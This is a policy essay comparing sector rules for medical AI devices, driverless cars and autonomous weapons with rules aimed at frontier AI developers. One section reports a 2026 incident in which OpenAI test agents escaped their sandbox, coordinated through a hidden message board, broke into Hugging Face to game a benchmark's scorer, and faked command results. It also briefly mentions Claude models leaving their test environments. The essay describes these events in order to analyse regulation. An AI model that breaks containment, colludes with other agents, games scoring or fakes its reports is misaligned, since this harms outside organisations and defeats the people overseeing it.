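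The FDA's list of authorised AI devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) puts the share for radiology at about 76%. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies* found that 1,195 of the 1,247 devices listed in July 2025, or 96%, had come through the 510(k) pathway.

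The 510(k) route does not require the maker to test a device on patients before clearance. A company can show that its program resembles an older one, which may itself have been cleared for resembling a still older one, and perhaps nobody in the chain ran a good clinical study. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* describes how gaps in the evidence pass down these chains. A program may find more suspicious spots on a scan without making any patient better off, and only three of the cleared devices were tested for that benefit.

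Weaker evidence is more common but still limited. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism* cites a review of 903 devices in which 24% had no clinical performance study. Of the studies that existed, 8% were prospective, meaning researchers designed the test before collecting the cases, and 2% were randomised trials.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* matched the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices to its recall database. MedTech Dive reports that 60 of the 950 devices had 182 recall events, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors, and that about 43% of recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were more likely to be recalled, by a factor of 2.8 according to *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*.

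*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* followed 903 devices, of which makers recalled 43, or 4.8%. Devices with missing information about clinical studies had 1.39 times the recall rate of devices with published studies, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference. Recalls also undercount failures. If a radiologist misses a tumour because the software missed it, the radiologist may never find out, and then nobody reports the failure.

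### Changing a device after the FDA has cleared it

A company that changes a medical device usually has to submit a new application to the FDA, which makes little sense for software that its developers want to improve every few months. In 2022 Congress authorised an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. The company describes in its original application the changes it intends to make and how it will test each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, later versions that follow it need no new application, provided the device remains safe and effective.

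Suppose a program finds strokes on brain scans. Its maker might plan to retrain it twice a year on images from new scanners, and commit to releasing a new version only if it finds at least as many strokes in a fixed set of test scans. The FDA then reviews the test rather than each new version.

This arrangement is sensible for a program with one job, but such a plan is much harder to write for a tool built on another company's general-purpose model. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that the tool's maker may not know how the developer trained, tested or updated the model. If the developer replaces the model, the hospital's tool may start giving different answers even though its maker changed nothing. The maker could insist on a frozen version of the model, but it would then miss the developer's corrections.

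By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or produces images. Europe certified at least one in 2025, Prof. Valmed, which uses a version of ChatGPT to search a curated collection of guidelines and medical literature.

The FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 on how it might handle such devices. Testers usually try a device on a representative sample of inputs, but a generative tool may accept too many possible inputs for that to be practical, according to a passage from the paper quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, describes the alternative, which borrows from the way medical schools and licensing boards assess doctors. A tool would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour. Its maker would then check it in practice,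 for example by running it silently alongside doctors and comparing its answers with theirs. The agency would want more evidence for tools that do more without supervision or whose mistakes would have worse consequences.

In *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has offered this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. The paper leaves open whether monitoring would require new powers. The agency says the paper proposes no policy, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that formal guidance is the goal.

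The paper treats developers of general-purpose models mainly as suppliers. A developer could give the FDA a confidential file about its model, which device makers could refer to in their own applications. According to Applied Clinical Trials (2026), the file would not count as authorisation of the model, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product safe.

### The chatbot that is not intended for diagnosis

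In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets people upload their medical records and ask about test results. HMP Global's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. OpenAI cannot use the exemption for software that advises doctors, because ChatGPT Health's users are patients. It relies instead on the product's intended use. The launch page describes it as supporting medical care and says it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

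Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that a disclaimer cannot settle whether a chatbot is a medical device. The FDA may infer a product's intended use from other evidence, including how the product works and what its maker knows about its customers. OpenAI knows that people describe their symptoms and ask what is wrong. Martin and Peile say that if the company builds nothing to stop them, diagnosis is one of the intended uses.

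Taken literally, this could make any search engine a medical device, since people type symptoms there too. Martin and Peile make a better point when they compare ChatGPT Health with medical websites. A website gives every reader the same page, while the chatbot applies medical information to one person's records, which is much closer to what a doctor does.

The FDA's leaders have leaned towards not regulating chatbots. Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said in January that companies whose software is "simply providing information" can offer it without FDA regulation, Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA* reported. The August paper leaves the question more open. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), it considers how a conversation can move from information to advice, and whether telling patients to talk to their doctor makes the advice any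 less directive.

For now, a company that sells a program for one kind of X-ray needs clearance, while a company whose chatbot discusses every disease with millions of people does not. The difference is hard to justify by risk. It exists because makers can largely control whether they need clearance by how they describe their products.

### Who lets a driverless car onto the road

American car safety law requires even less in advance. NHTSA writes the federal vehicle standards, which cover features such as brakes, lights and crash protection, but it does not approve new models. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles comply, and NHTSA can test them later. No federal standard covers how well software drives, so a self-driving car with ordinary controls can meet all the standards. A company that wants to leave out the steering wheel may need an exemption, which covers at most 2,500 vehicles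 a year.

Most of the federal system therefore operates after something has gone wrong. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect has five working days to notify the agency and must fix the defect free of charge. For a driverless car, a recall is often just a software update that the company sends over the internet.

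States license drivers, and some also require permits for self-driving cars. In California a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test with a safety driver, to test without one, and to offer driverless cars to the public. To charge passengers, it also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission. Texas had no comparable permit until it passed a law in 2025 requiring one for commercial driverless services.

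Cars that need a supervising driver mostly fall outside these permits, because the person in the seat is legally the driver. NHTSA can still investigate them. In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that some had run red lights or broken other traffic laws while using "Full Self-Driving" software.

### Cruise, from accident to sanction

In August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to sell driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On the night of 2 October a human driver hit a woman crossing a street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped. Its software then steered it toward the side of the road, and the car dragged her about 20 feet, trapped underneath.

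Cruise told regulators about the collision but was much less forthcoming about the dragging. The sanctions were mostly about that.

| Authority | Date | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| California Department of Motor Vehicles | October 2023 | Suspended Cruise's driverless permits, citing danger to the public and misrepresentation |
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 penalty for withholding information |
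| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports |
| Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 fine for a false report |

Cruise also recalled 950 cars in November 2023 to change what the software did after a collision. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

The fines add up to about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of that spending, and could hardly have deterred anyone. Losing the permits hurt Cruise much more. California acted 22 days after the accident and did not have to prove in court that the software was defective, because Cruise could operate only with the state's continued permission. The federal system alone would have produced a recall and, a year later, a fine.

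The case also depended on evidence that Cruise did not control. The injured woman and the emergency crew knew what had happened, and the car had recorded it. An AI company that has a serious accident inside its own data centre may have no such witnesses.

### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights when children may be crossing. In September 2025 someone filmed a car from Waymo, the driverless car company owned by Google's parent, driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, many caught by cameras on the buses.

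Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December, having already updated their software. But the district said that cars had kept passing buses after the update. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot impose penalties, began its own inquiry.

Nobody was hurt in these incidents, and Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers have. Still, the company's first repair seems not to have worked, and officials found out because the buses had cameras. A fault in shared software affects thousands of cars at once, which makes it dangerous but also easier to notice than nineteen separate cases of human drivers passing a bus.

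### The Pentagon's test of human judgment

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It sets out a procedure for approving such weapons, although many people think it bans them.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department deliberately left "appropriate" undefined because it thinks the right level varies with the weapon and the situation. It does not require a person to approve each shot, so a commander who knows how a weapon behaves and decides to release it in a particular area for a particular hour may have exercised enough judgment.

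Senior officials have to review most autonomous weapons twice, before development and before the armed forces receive them. They check whether the weapon works as intended in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and whether it complies with the laws of war. Some weapons are exempt, such as human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need.

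Within one government this can work well enough, since the reviewers can demand to see the software and watch the tests. But the department that sets the standard also wants the weapon. The secretary can rewrite the directive and only has to inform Congress. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, no outside agency can withdraw its permit.

### Anthropic's two conditions

In 2026 Anthropic, an AI supplier to the Defense Department, tried to add rules of its own. It had a contract worth up to $200 million, with terms that ruled out using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to obtain AI under contracts that permitted any lawful use.

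The department said it had no plans for either use, but that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. Amodei replied that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet address what AI makes possible in surveillance. Elected governments normally decide how to fight, and suppliers of artillery shells do not attach conditions to their use. But a company that thinks its product will fail in a certain use has a good reason to say so, whether it makes shells or AI.

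Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February. When Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said it had kept similar limits. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures in March. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

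The dispute complicates the case for regulating uses of AI and leaving models alone. Anthropic's conditions were application rules, and the customer they restricted was powerful enough to punish the company for them. A contract also covers only one supplier. If the department could get the same service from a competitor with fewer restrictions, the main effect of the conditions would be to change which company it paid.

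### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its review conference in November 2026 was supposed to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a treaty finished by the end of that year.

The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without binding rules. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of experts will have two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Since the convention works by consensus, any one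 of them could have stopped it. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings had already been cancelled that week because of Russia's objections to the procedure.

The understanding on human involvement that Trump and Xi had reached two days earlier falls far short of a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and limits on the rest. A government could accept that understanding and still build most of the weapons the Red Cross wants banned.

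A month before the conference, 163 states had backed a call in the UN General Assembly to negotiate. Many countries therefore want a rule, but the countries that oppose one have the weapons.

### When arms control succeeds

In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre looked at past attempts to restrict weapons and sorted the reasons for success into two groups. Governments have to want restraint, which depends on how useful a weapon is compared with how horrible or destabilising it seems. Restraint also has to be feasible, which is more likely if the rule is clear, states can comply with it and check on one another, and few countries have to take part.

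In 1995, members of the same convention agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently. Lamberth and Scharre consider that ban a success so far. The table applies their conditions to both weapons.

| Condition | Blinding lasers | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Military value | Low | High, and probably rising |
| Perceived horror | High | High to campaigners, disputed by several armed forces |
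| Clarity | Bans lasers designed to blind | No agreement on how much human judgment is enough |
| Ability to comply | Easy, since nobody depended on them | Harder once armies rely on them for defence |
| Verification | No inspections | The decisive part is software |
| Countries needed | Most, but few wanted the weapon | Many, and drones are cheap |

The laser ban has lasted without inspectors, so verification is not always necessary. Verification matters when governments badly want what they have promised to give up. Lamberth and Scharre also find that a treaty's legal status has little effect on whether states obey it. States obey because they fear that an enemy will respond in kind. On that view, the lack of a binding mandate in Geneva is a smaller problem than the opposition of the United States and Russia.

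The history of weapons bans also shows the danger of vague rules. Before the First World War, governments had banned poison gas delivered by projectiles, so Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres in 1915. A ban on weapons without human judgment would invite similar evasion. An army could claim to comply by giving one tired operator two seconds to approve each of several hundred targets at the press of a button.

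Simple, complete bans have held up better in wartime than rules that permit some uses, partly because nobody can mistake a violation for an accident. In 1940 German bombers strayed off course and hit central London, and both sides soon abandoned the restraint they had shown about bombing cities. A faulty autonomous weapon could likewise cause an agreement to collapse, even if the weapon's owner meant to keep it.

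### What an inspector of drones would see

Koonin and Amodei may be right that bans on particular uses are among the easiest agreements to reach, but enforcing them is another matter.

A rule that requires human confirmation would allow a small armed drone to recognise a tank through its camera and wait for an operator to confirm the attack, but forbid it to attack without waiting. The permitted and forbidden drones have the same body, camera, chip and explosive, and could differ by a single software setting. The army has a strong reason to change that setting as soon as the enemy jams the radio link, because the operator's confirmation can no longer reach the drone and it is useless without it.

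Lamberth and Scharre suggest several ways round the problem, and each costs something:

- Inspectors could examine the software. Since the owner could update it after they left, they would also need devices on the weapons that report every change. An update on the eve of a war might then set off a false alarm.
- Designers could fix the permitted behaviour in hardware. This resembles the proposal for chips that can only run AI models, and armies would lose the ability to adapt.
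- States could ban something visible instead, such as all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous. Inspectors could check that. But armies now use such drones in enormous numbers, so they would be giving up far more than the thing that worries people.
- States could regulate behaviour, such as how close an uncrewed ship may come to other vessels. This works at sea in peacetime and does nothing about AI in nuclear command systems, which no outsider can observe.

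Lamberth and Scharre's last option is to control chips. They conclude that restricting AI through computing power is most effective at the training stage, which is awkward for opponents of a moratorium. Even controls that let some chips through could work there, because a forbidden training run needs so many, whereas a drone needs only one small chip.

A limit on the largest training runs would be easier to verify than a ban on weapons that choose their own targets, because a data centre like New Carlisle is much harder to hide than a software setting. Governments would still give up much less under the weapons ban, which is a substantial advantage. But people who reject a moratorium because nobody could check compliance can't consistently recommend this ban as the enforceable alternative. They would have to argue that the ban is worth having even if states cheat. That may well be true, but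 supporters of a moratorium could make the same argument.

This objection applies less to Koonin's proposed ban on attacking nuclear command systems with AI, because the victim might notice such an attack. The same is true of a ban on using autonomous weapons against civilians. Investigators can often establish afterwards that an attack happened, even when they can't trace it to a particular line of code.

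### Which conditions make sector rules work

Transport has the most effective rules of the three sectors, although its federal test before a product goes on sale is the least demanding. The explanation seems to be that a driverless car fails in public. Pedestrians and police officers see what it does, and the company cannot explain away a video of its car passing a school bus. In medicine, a wrong answer from software looks much like a doctor's mistake or the usual course of a disease, so a regulator that requires too little evidence before release has trouble making up for it later. The FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before release in exchange for monitoring afterward would work only if somebody tracked outcomes, and at present hardly anybody does.

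Sector rules also work better when it is clear what triggers them. Whether a car has a driver is usually clear, although Tesla's case is disputed. The medical test of "intended use" and the military test of "appropriate" judgment are much less clear, and both let the regulated party choose the description that suits it. Lawmakers could make the medical test clearer by basing it on how large numbers of people use a product, which would bring ChatGPT Health within the rules. They would then have to decide what evidence a company could provide for a chatbot that discusses every disease.

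California could stop Cruise in three weeks because it could revoke a permit the company needed. The FDA has similar power over device makers, who cannot sell to American hospitals without its clearance. No regulator has such power over the Defense Department, let alone the Russian army. A regulator's independence matters as much as its legal power. NHTSA does not operate robotaxis and the FDA does not sell X-ray software, but the officials who apply Directive 3000.09 work for the department that buys the weapons.

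Regulators in transport and medicine also learn by letting some accidents happen. One woman's serious injury led to a recall of 950 cars, and 19 illegal passes led to a recall of 3,067. This approach is a reasonable way to improve products whose failures are limited and happen one at a time.

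## Whether rules on applications reach dangers that arise during development

Sector regulators need a product to regulate. A model that its developer is still training or testing has no customers, so the FDA has no intended use to review and California has no permit to withdraw. Application rules therefore do not cover harm that the model does at that stage. This objection lacked a good example for years, until agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company in July 2026.

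### An exam that spread to another company

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It wanted to know what safeguards they would need, so it tested them with fewer safeguards than its products have, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and in each one an AI agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of text as proof. Agents were supposed to work alone and without the internet.

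The test included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and agents stuck on these rarely gave up. They found ways to leave each other messages on an internal server and then to reach the internet. The unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. Some agents went on to break into Hugging Face, where they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data.

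Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack.

The agents' most common reason for the attack was to learn how the test's scorer worked so they could trick it. Many had already obtained the hidden strings by cheating, but had read that the scorer might reject answers found that way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have raised their scores. One agent reasoned that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" but still served the goal.

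A research model that OpenAI never intended to release accounted for most of this activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%. The activity had also started before the test, during training runs in May. OpenAI later found that unauthorised messages became more common as one of those runs went on, and that training had reinforced agents' tendency to probe the computers around them.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
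|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team at OpenAI notices some of this |
| 4–8 July | Agents' activity crashes the server, OpenAI rebuilds it, and agents set up a new message board |
| 10–13 July | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and break into its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
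| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its agents were involved |

OpenAI therefore had some evidence about six weeks before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them. The managers who dealt with the crash in July did not realise agents had been using the server as a message board.

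Hugging Face, the victim, made the attack public three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. It was a witness that OpenAI did not control, as the injured woman was for Cruise, but nobody outside OpenAI could see what agents were doing on the company's internal network. OpenAI's records may not always be reliable. In more than 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined, an agent had faked the result of a command. The fakes were easy to spot, and the investigators found no sign that agents had altered the original transcripts.

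OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, and the investigators agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards were adequate or how well it had responded.

Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports a similar problem at Anthropic, which said in July that its Claude models had left their testing environments and got into the systems of three outside organisations.

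### Who had authority beforehand

No federal agency had the job of checking how OpenAI ran its tests. California came closest with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025. Most of the law's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models (Wilson Sonsini, *California enacts major AI safety legislation for frontier AI developers*, 2025).

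As written, California's law therefore covers internal deployment. But an official from the emergency office told state legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for an incident report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Companies must report only a narrow set of incidents, such as those that injure people or involve dangerously deceptive behaviour outside an evaluation. Amendments had limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm, according to a staff analysis for the California Assembly. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered.

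State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. The bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits and a means of shutting models down. Wiener was running for Congress when he made this claim, and a yearly audit could easily miss a message board that agents set up in a few hours. But an auditor might have asked OpenAI in advance how it would notice such a board.

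OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but has now asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also say California must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, so a gap in California's could matter elsewhere.

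A supporter of application rules could reply that testing a model's hacking ability is a use of the model, and that a government could license such tests, much as it registers laboratories that keep dangerous pathogens. Such a licensing rule would have covered ExploitGym, but not the training runs in which the behaviour began. It would also apply mainly to companies that develop frontier models, so in practice it would regulate developers rather than applications.

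### The reply that hacking is already illegal

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, both argued that existing law applies to AI companies. Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over them, but CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) says it was unclear which rules he meant. Anews' *Trump cites Justice Department, FBI as guardrails against artificial intelligence risks* (2026) reports that he told Time magazine later that month that his guardrail was the Department of Justice.

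In a post quoted in The Tribune's *Existing US laws can hold AI firms, CEOs liable for dangerous products*, Khan wrote that there is "no AI exemption from laws already on the books". She has named laws on hacking, defective products, negligence and unfair business practices, some of which fit the July attack better than others.

| Law | What it generally requires | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
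| Hacking | Somebody intentionally gained access without permission | Poorly, if no employee intended the attack |
| Product liability | Somebody supplied a defective product | Poorly, because OpenAI never released the main model |
| Unfair practices | A business practice injured consumers | Unclear; Khan's own example is a company "shipping" flawed tools |
| Negligence | Carelessness caused a loss | Best, because OpenAI had warning signs |

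The law applies to OpenAI, though mostly through negligence. California's attorney general and the Federal Trade Commission have both opened investigations. Prosecutors can sometimes act before harm occurs. Khan said in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026) that Florida's attorney general was asking a court for an injunction, which can require a company to stop a practice.

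Khan also has an argument about the race between companies, based on a 1934 Supreme Court decision that, according to *A Reminder From Lina Khan* (Wright, 2026), outlawed a "race to the bottom". The case presumably involved a company that sold sweets to children as a kind of lottery, which pushed competitors to do the same or lose sales. A regulator could try to apply the decision to companies that cut back on safety because their rivals do, and could act before there is a product. But judges would have to accept that training a model too quickly is comparable to the sales practice in that case.

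Lind treats Trump and Khan as agreeing that existing laws, with modifications, are adequate, which is close to Trump's view but not to Khan's. In *Slippery slop*, Khan writes that "Congress will need to legislate" and suggests mandatory tests of advanced systems and independent supervision. She thinks governments should enforce the laws they have while they write new ones. She also doubts that the Trump administration wants to enforce the law against powerful companies, which would leave its guardrail rather weak.

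Suppose prosecutors and courts did everything Khan asks. A company that expects to pay for any damage has a reason to prevent it. If an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion, the company's expected bill is

1/1,000 × $10 billion = $10 million a year,

and it should be willing to spend up to that amount to remove the risk. Now suppose the accident would do $10 trillion of damage and the company is worth $1 trillion. It cannot lose more than it has, so its expected bill is $1 billion a year when the expected damage is $10 billion. If victims had only a 50% chance of winning in court, the bill would fall to $500 million, a twentieth of the damage.

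Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. The losses from the July attack were well below that level, and a court could order full compensation for Hugging Face. Nobody could compensate the victims of an engineered pandemic, and after the worst outcomes that Amodei and others fear, there might be no court to sue in. Executives have a reason to avoid such a disaster because they would suffer too, but their personal loss would be a tiny part of the total. The threat of prison could deter an executive who doesn't fear bankruptcy, but prosecutors usually have to prove intent or recklessness, and a sentence would come too late for the victims.

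For this reason, governments do not normally rely on lawsuits alone when an accident could be enormous. Khan's own examples are banks, drugs and nuclear power. Companies in all three industries need official permission before they can operate or sell.

Heavier liability could also discourage a company from looking for problems, because its internal reports could become evidence at trial. Senators from both parties want to extend civil and criminal liability to the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Liability can still be useful, but it works better when someone outside the company also has the right to look for problems.

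### How a European law about uses acquired rules for models

The EU began with rules on applications and found them incomplete. In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that classified AI systems by their use. It listed grading exams, scoring credit, choosing job applicants and running critical infrastructure as high-risk uses and set strict requirements for them.

A general-purpose model has no particular use until somebody gives it one. The New York Times' *The Surprising Thing A.I. Engineers Will Tell You if You Let Them* (2023) called the European Commission's approach of regulating AI by its use a "category error" for such models. For high-risk uses, the Commission's draft AI Act also required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is impossible for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

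The column gave the example of a personal assistant, which a regulator might rate as low-risk. Its user asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant, and the assistant causes a disruption that makes a third of the diners cancel. The agents in July behaved similarly when they broke into a company to find out how their test was scored.

ChatGPT appeared while European legislators were negotiating the AI Act, and the final version, adopted in 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Developers must document their models and give information to companies that build products with them. If a model carries systemic risk, its developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

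The EU has postponed most of the duties for high-risk uses, which were due to start in August 2026. According to The National Law Review, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. A few outright bans, including one on inferring emotions at work, have applied since February 2025. But the Commission will have been enforcing the rules on models for 16 months before the first high-risk duties begin.

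One reason for the delay was that the technical standards for high-risk systems were not ready. Writing rules for many different uses takes a long time, even for a willing regulator.

Even the added chapter might not have covered the model that led the July attack, because the Act excludes research models that are not yet on the market and OpenAI never meant to release that model. A company could therefore keep its most dangerous model for internal use and have few obligations to the Commission.

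### Rules for the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid this problem by applying the law to the company itself. In their example, the law would cover a company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the past year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The company would have duties whether or not it released anything.

Some advocates of regulating frontier developers as whole institutions compare them to banks. Regulators can approve each drug separately because a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. They supervise a bank as a whole because a failure in one part of it can suddenly make its products risky. AI companies seem closer to banks, since a fault in one model can spread when the company uses that model to build or monitor others.

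Some dangers do not come from any single model:

- A spy steals a training method that the company failed to protect.
- An employee sabotages the company's internal safety systems.
- A capable agent that knows nothing about pathogens works with a weaker model that does.
- Hundreds of small models, each below a compute threshold, work together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raised the last possibility in July 2025, a year before 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

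They also think that compute thresholds are becoming harder to apply. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the computing used to produce artificial training data, or a run that failed and was restarted. If a model keeps learning after release, its training never ends. Legislators could instead cover models with dangerous abilities, but then a developer could avoid regulation by not testing for those abilities. Annual spending is easier to measure and gives a company no reason to avoid testing.

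Most of the duties are still undecided. Ball and Ramakrishnan support some form of transparency. Without endorsing anything stricter, they describe a range that includes written plans for managing risk, a chief risk officer who reports to the board, independent auditors, and constant inspection like that at nuclear power stations. Ball has since joined OpenAI, which any such law would cover.

The choice of duties would have made a large difference in July. If OpenAI had been required to report new dangerous behaviour every three months, it could have reported only what its managers knew, and they did not understand what the agents were doing. A requirement to monitor agents during training, or an outside evaluator with access to internal messages, would have had a better chance of revealing this in late May. Koonin's objection that a supervised laboratory could leave the country would apply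 to any of these duties, but more strongly to the stricter ones.

A company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect this to be easy to spot among so few companies, and courts already know how to treat related firms as one. They worry more about dangerous abilities spreading to developers who spend far less than $1 billion. They admit they have no very good answer to this, beyond making critical infrastructure harder to attack. A moratorium has a similar weakness, because the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling.

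### Safety management systems

In May 2026, two months before the attack, the Berkeley computer scientist Ion Stoica took a position closer to the existing-law reply. His Fortune piece calling for continuous evaluation, *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica 2026), compares AI systems to people. Everyone is capable of crime, but governments punish people for what they do.

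Stoica calls his alternative an AI safety management system. The term is familiar from aviation, where airlines must collect reports of hazards and near misses and act on them before an accident happens. His version has three principles. Independent assessors would continuously check how AI systems behave in the real world, and tests before release would be only a baseline. Anything illegal for a person would be illegal when AI does it, and regulation would go no further. Duties would grow with a system's impact, autonomy and exposure, and companies that monitored honestly, disclosed incidents and fixed them quickly would have some legal protection.

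That protection is the most useful part for cases like the one in July. A company is more likely to report near misses, such as those its internal team observed in May, if the report will not be used to prosecute it. Khan's approach gives companies a stronger reason to be careful but also discourages them from reporting problems.

The weakness of Stoica's proposal is that it centres oversight on systems already in use, a stage OpenAI's research model never reached. He could extend continuous assessment to training and internal tests, since agents that attack another company are acting in the real world. But assessors would then need access to the developer's computers, and requiring that access would mean regulating developers as well as applications. The comparison with people is also limited because a dangerous model, unlike a dangerous person, can run as 1,200 copies at once.

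Stoica co-founded several AI companies and chairs three of them. One is Arena, which ranks AI models by user ratings, so it might benefit from a law requiring continuous assessment.

| | EU rules on models | California's SB 53 | Ball and Ramakrishnan | Stoica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duties | A general-purpose model on the market, with more duties above 10^25 operations | Over $500 million in revenue and a model above 10^26 operations | For example, over $1 billion a year on AI research | A system's impact, autonomy and exposure |
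| Main duties | Documentation, tests, incident reports, security | Published safety plans, incident reports, summaries of internal risks | Transparency, with stricter options | Continuous outside assessment |
| A model the company never releases | Probably not covered | Partly covered | Covered | Unclear |

### What remains for application rules

Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to dangers at the frontier. They exclude programs that do one job, such as processing insurance claims or recognising faces, and accept that some uses of AI may need new laws. In the hospital example, a developer rule could establish whether the company behind the general-purpose model had tested it properly and kept it secure, but not whether the diagnosis tool finds strokes in elderly patients. That requires testing the finished tool on such patients, which is the FDA's job.

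Stoica would rely less on separate rules, because his system covers any AI product in proportion to its effects. But his assessors would still need to know what counts as harm in a hospital or on a road, and sector regulators are most likely to know that. The EU keeps both kinds of rule in one law, although until August 2028 a European hospital that buys a diagnosis tool will depend mostly on the older medical device rules.
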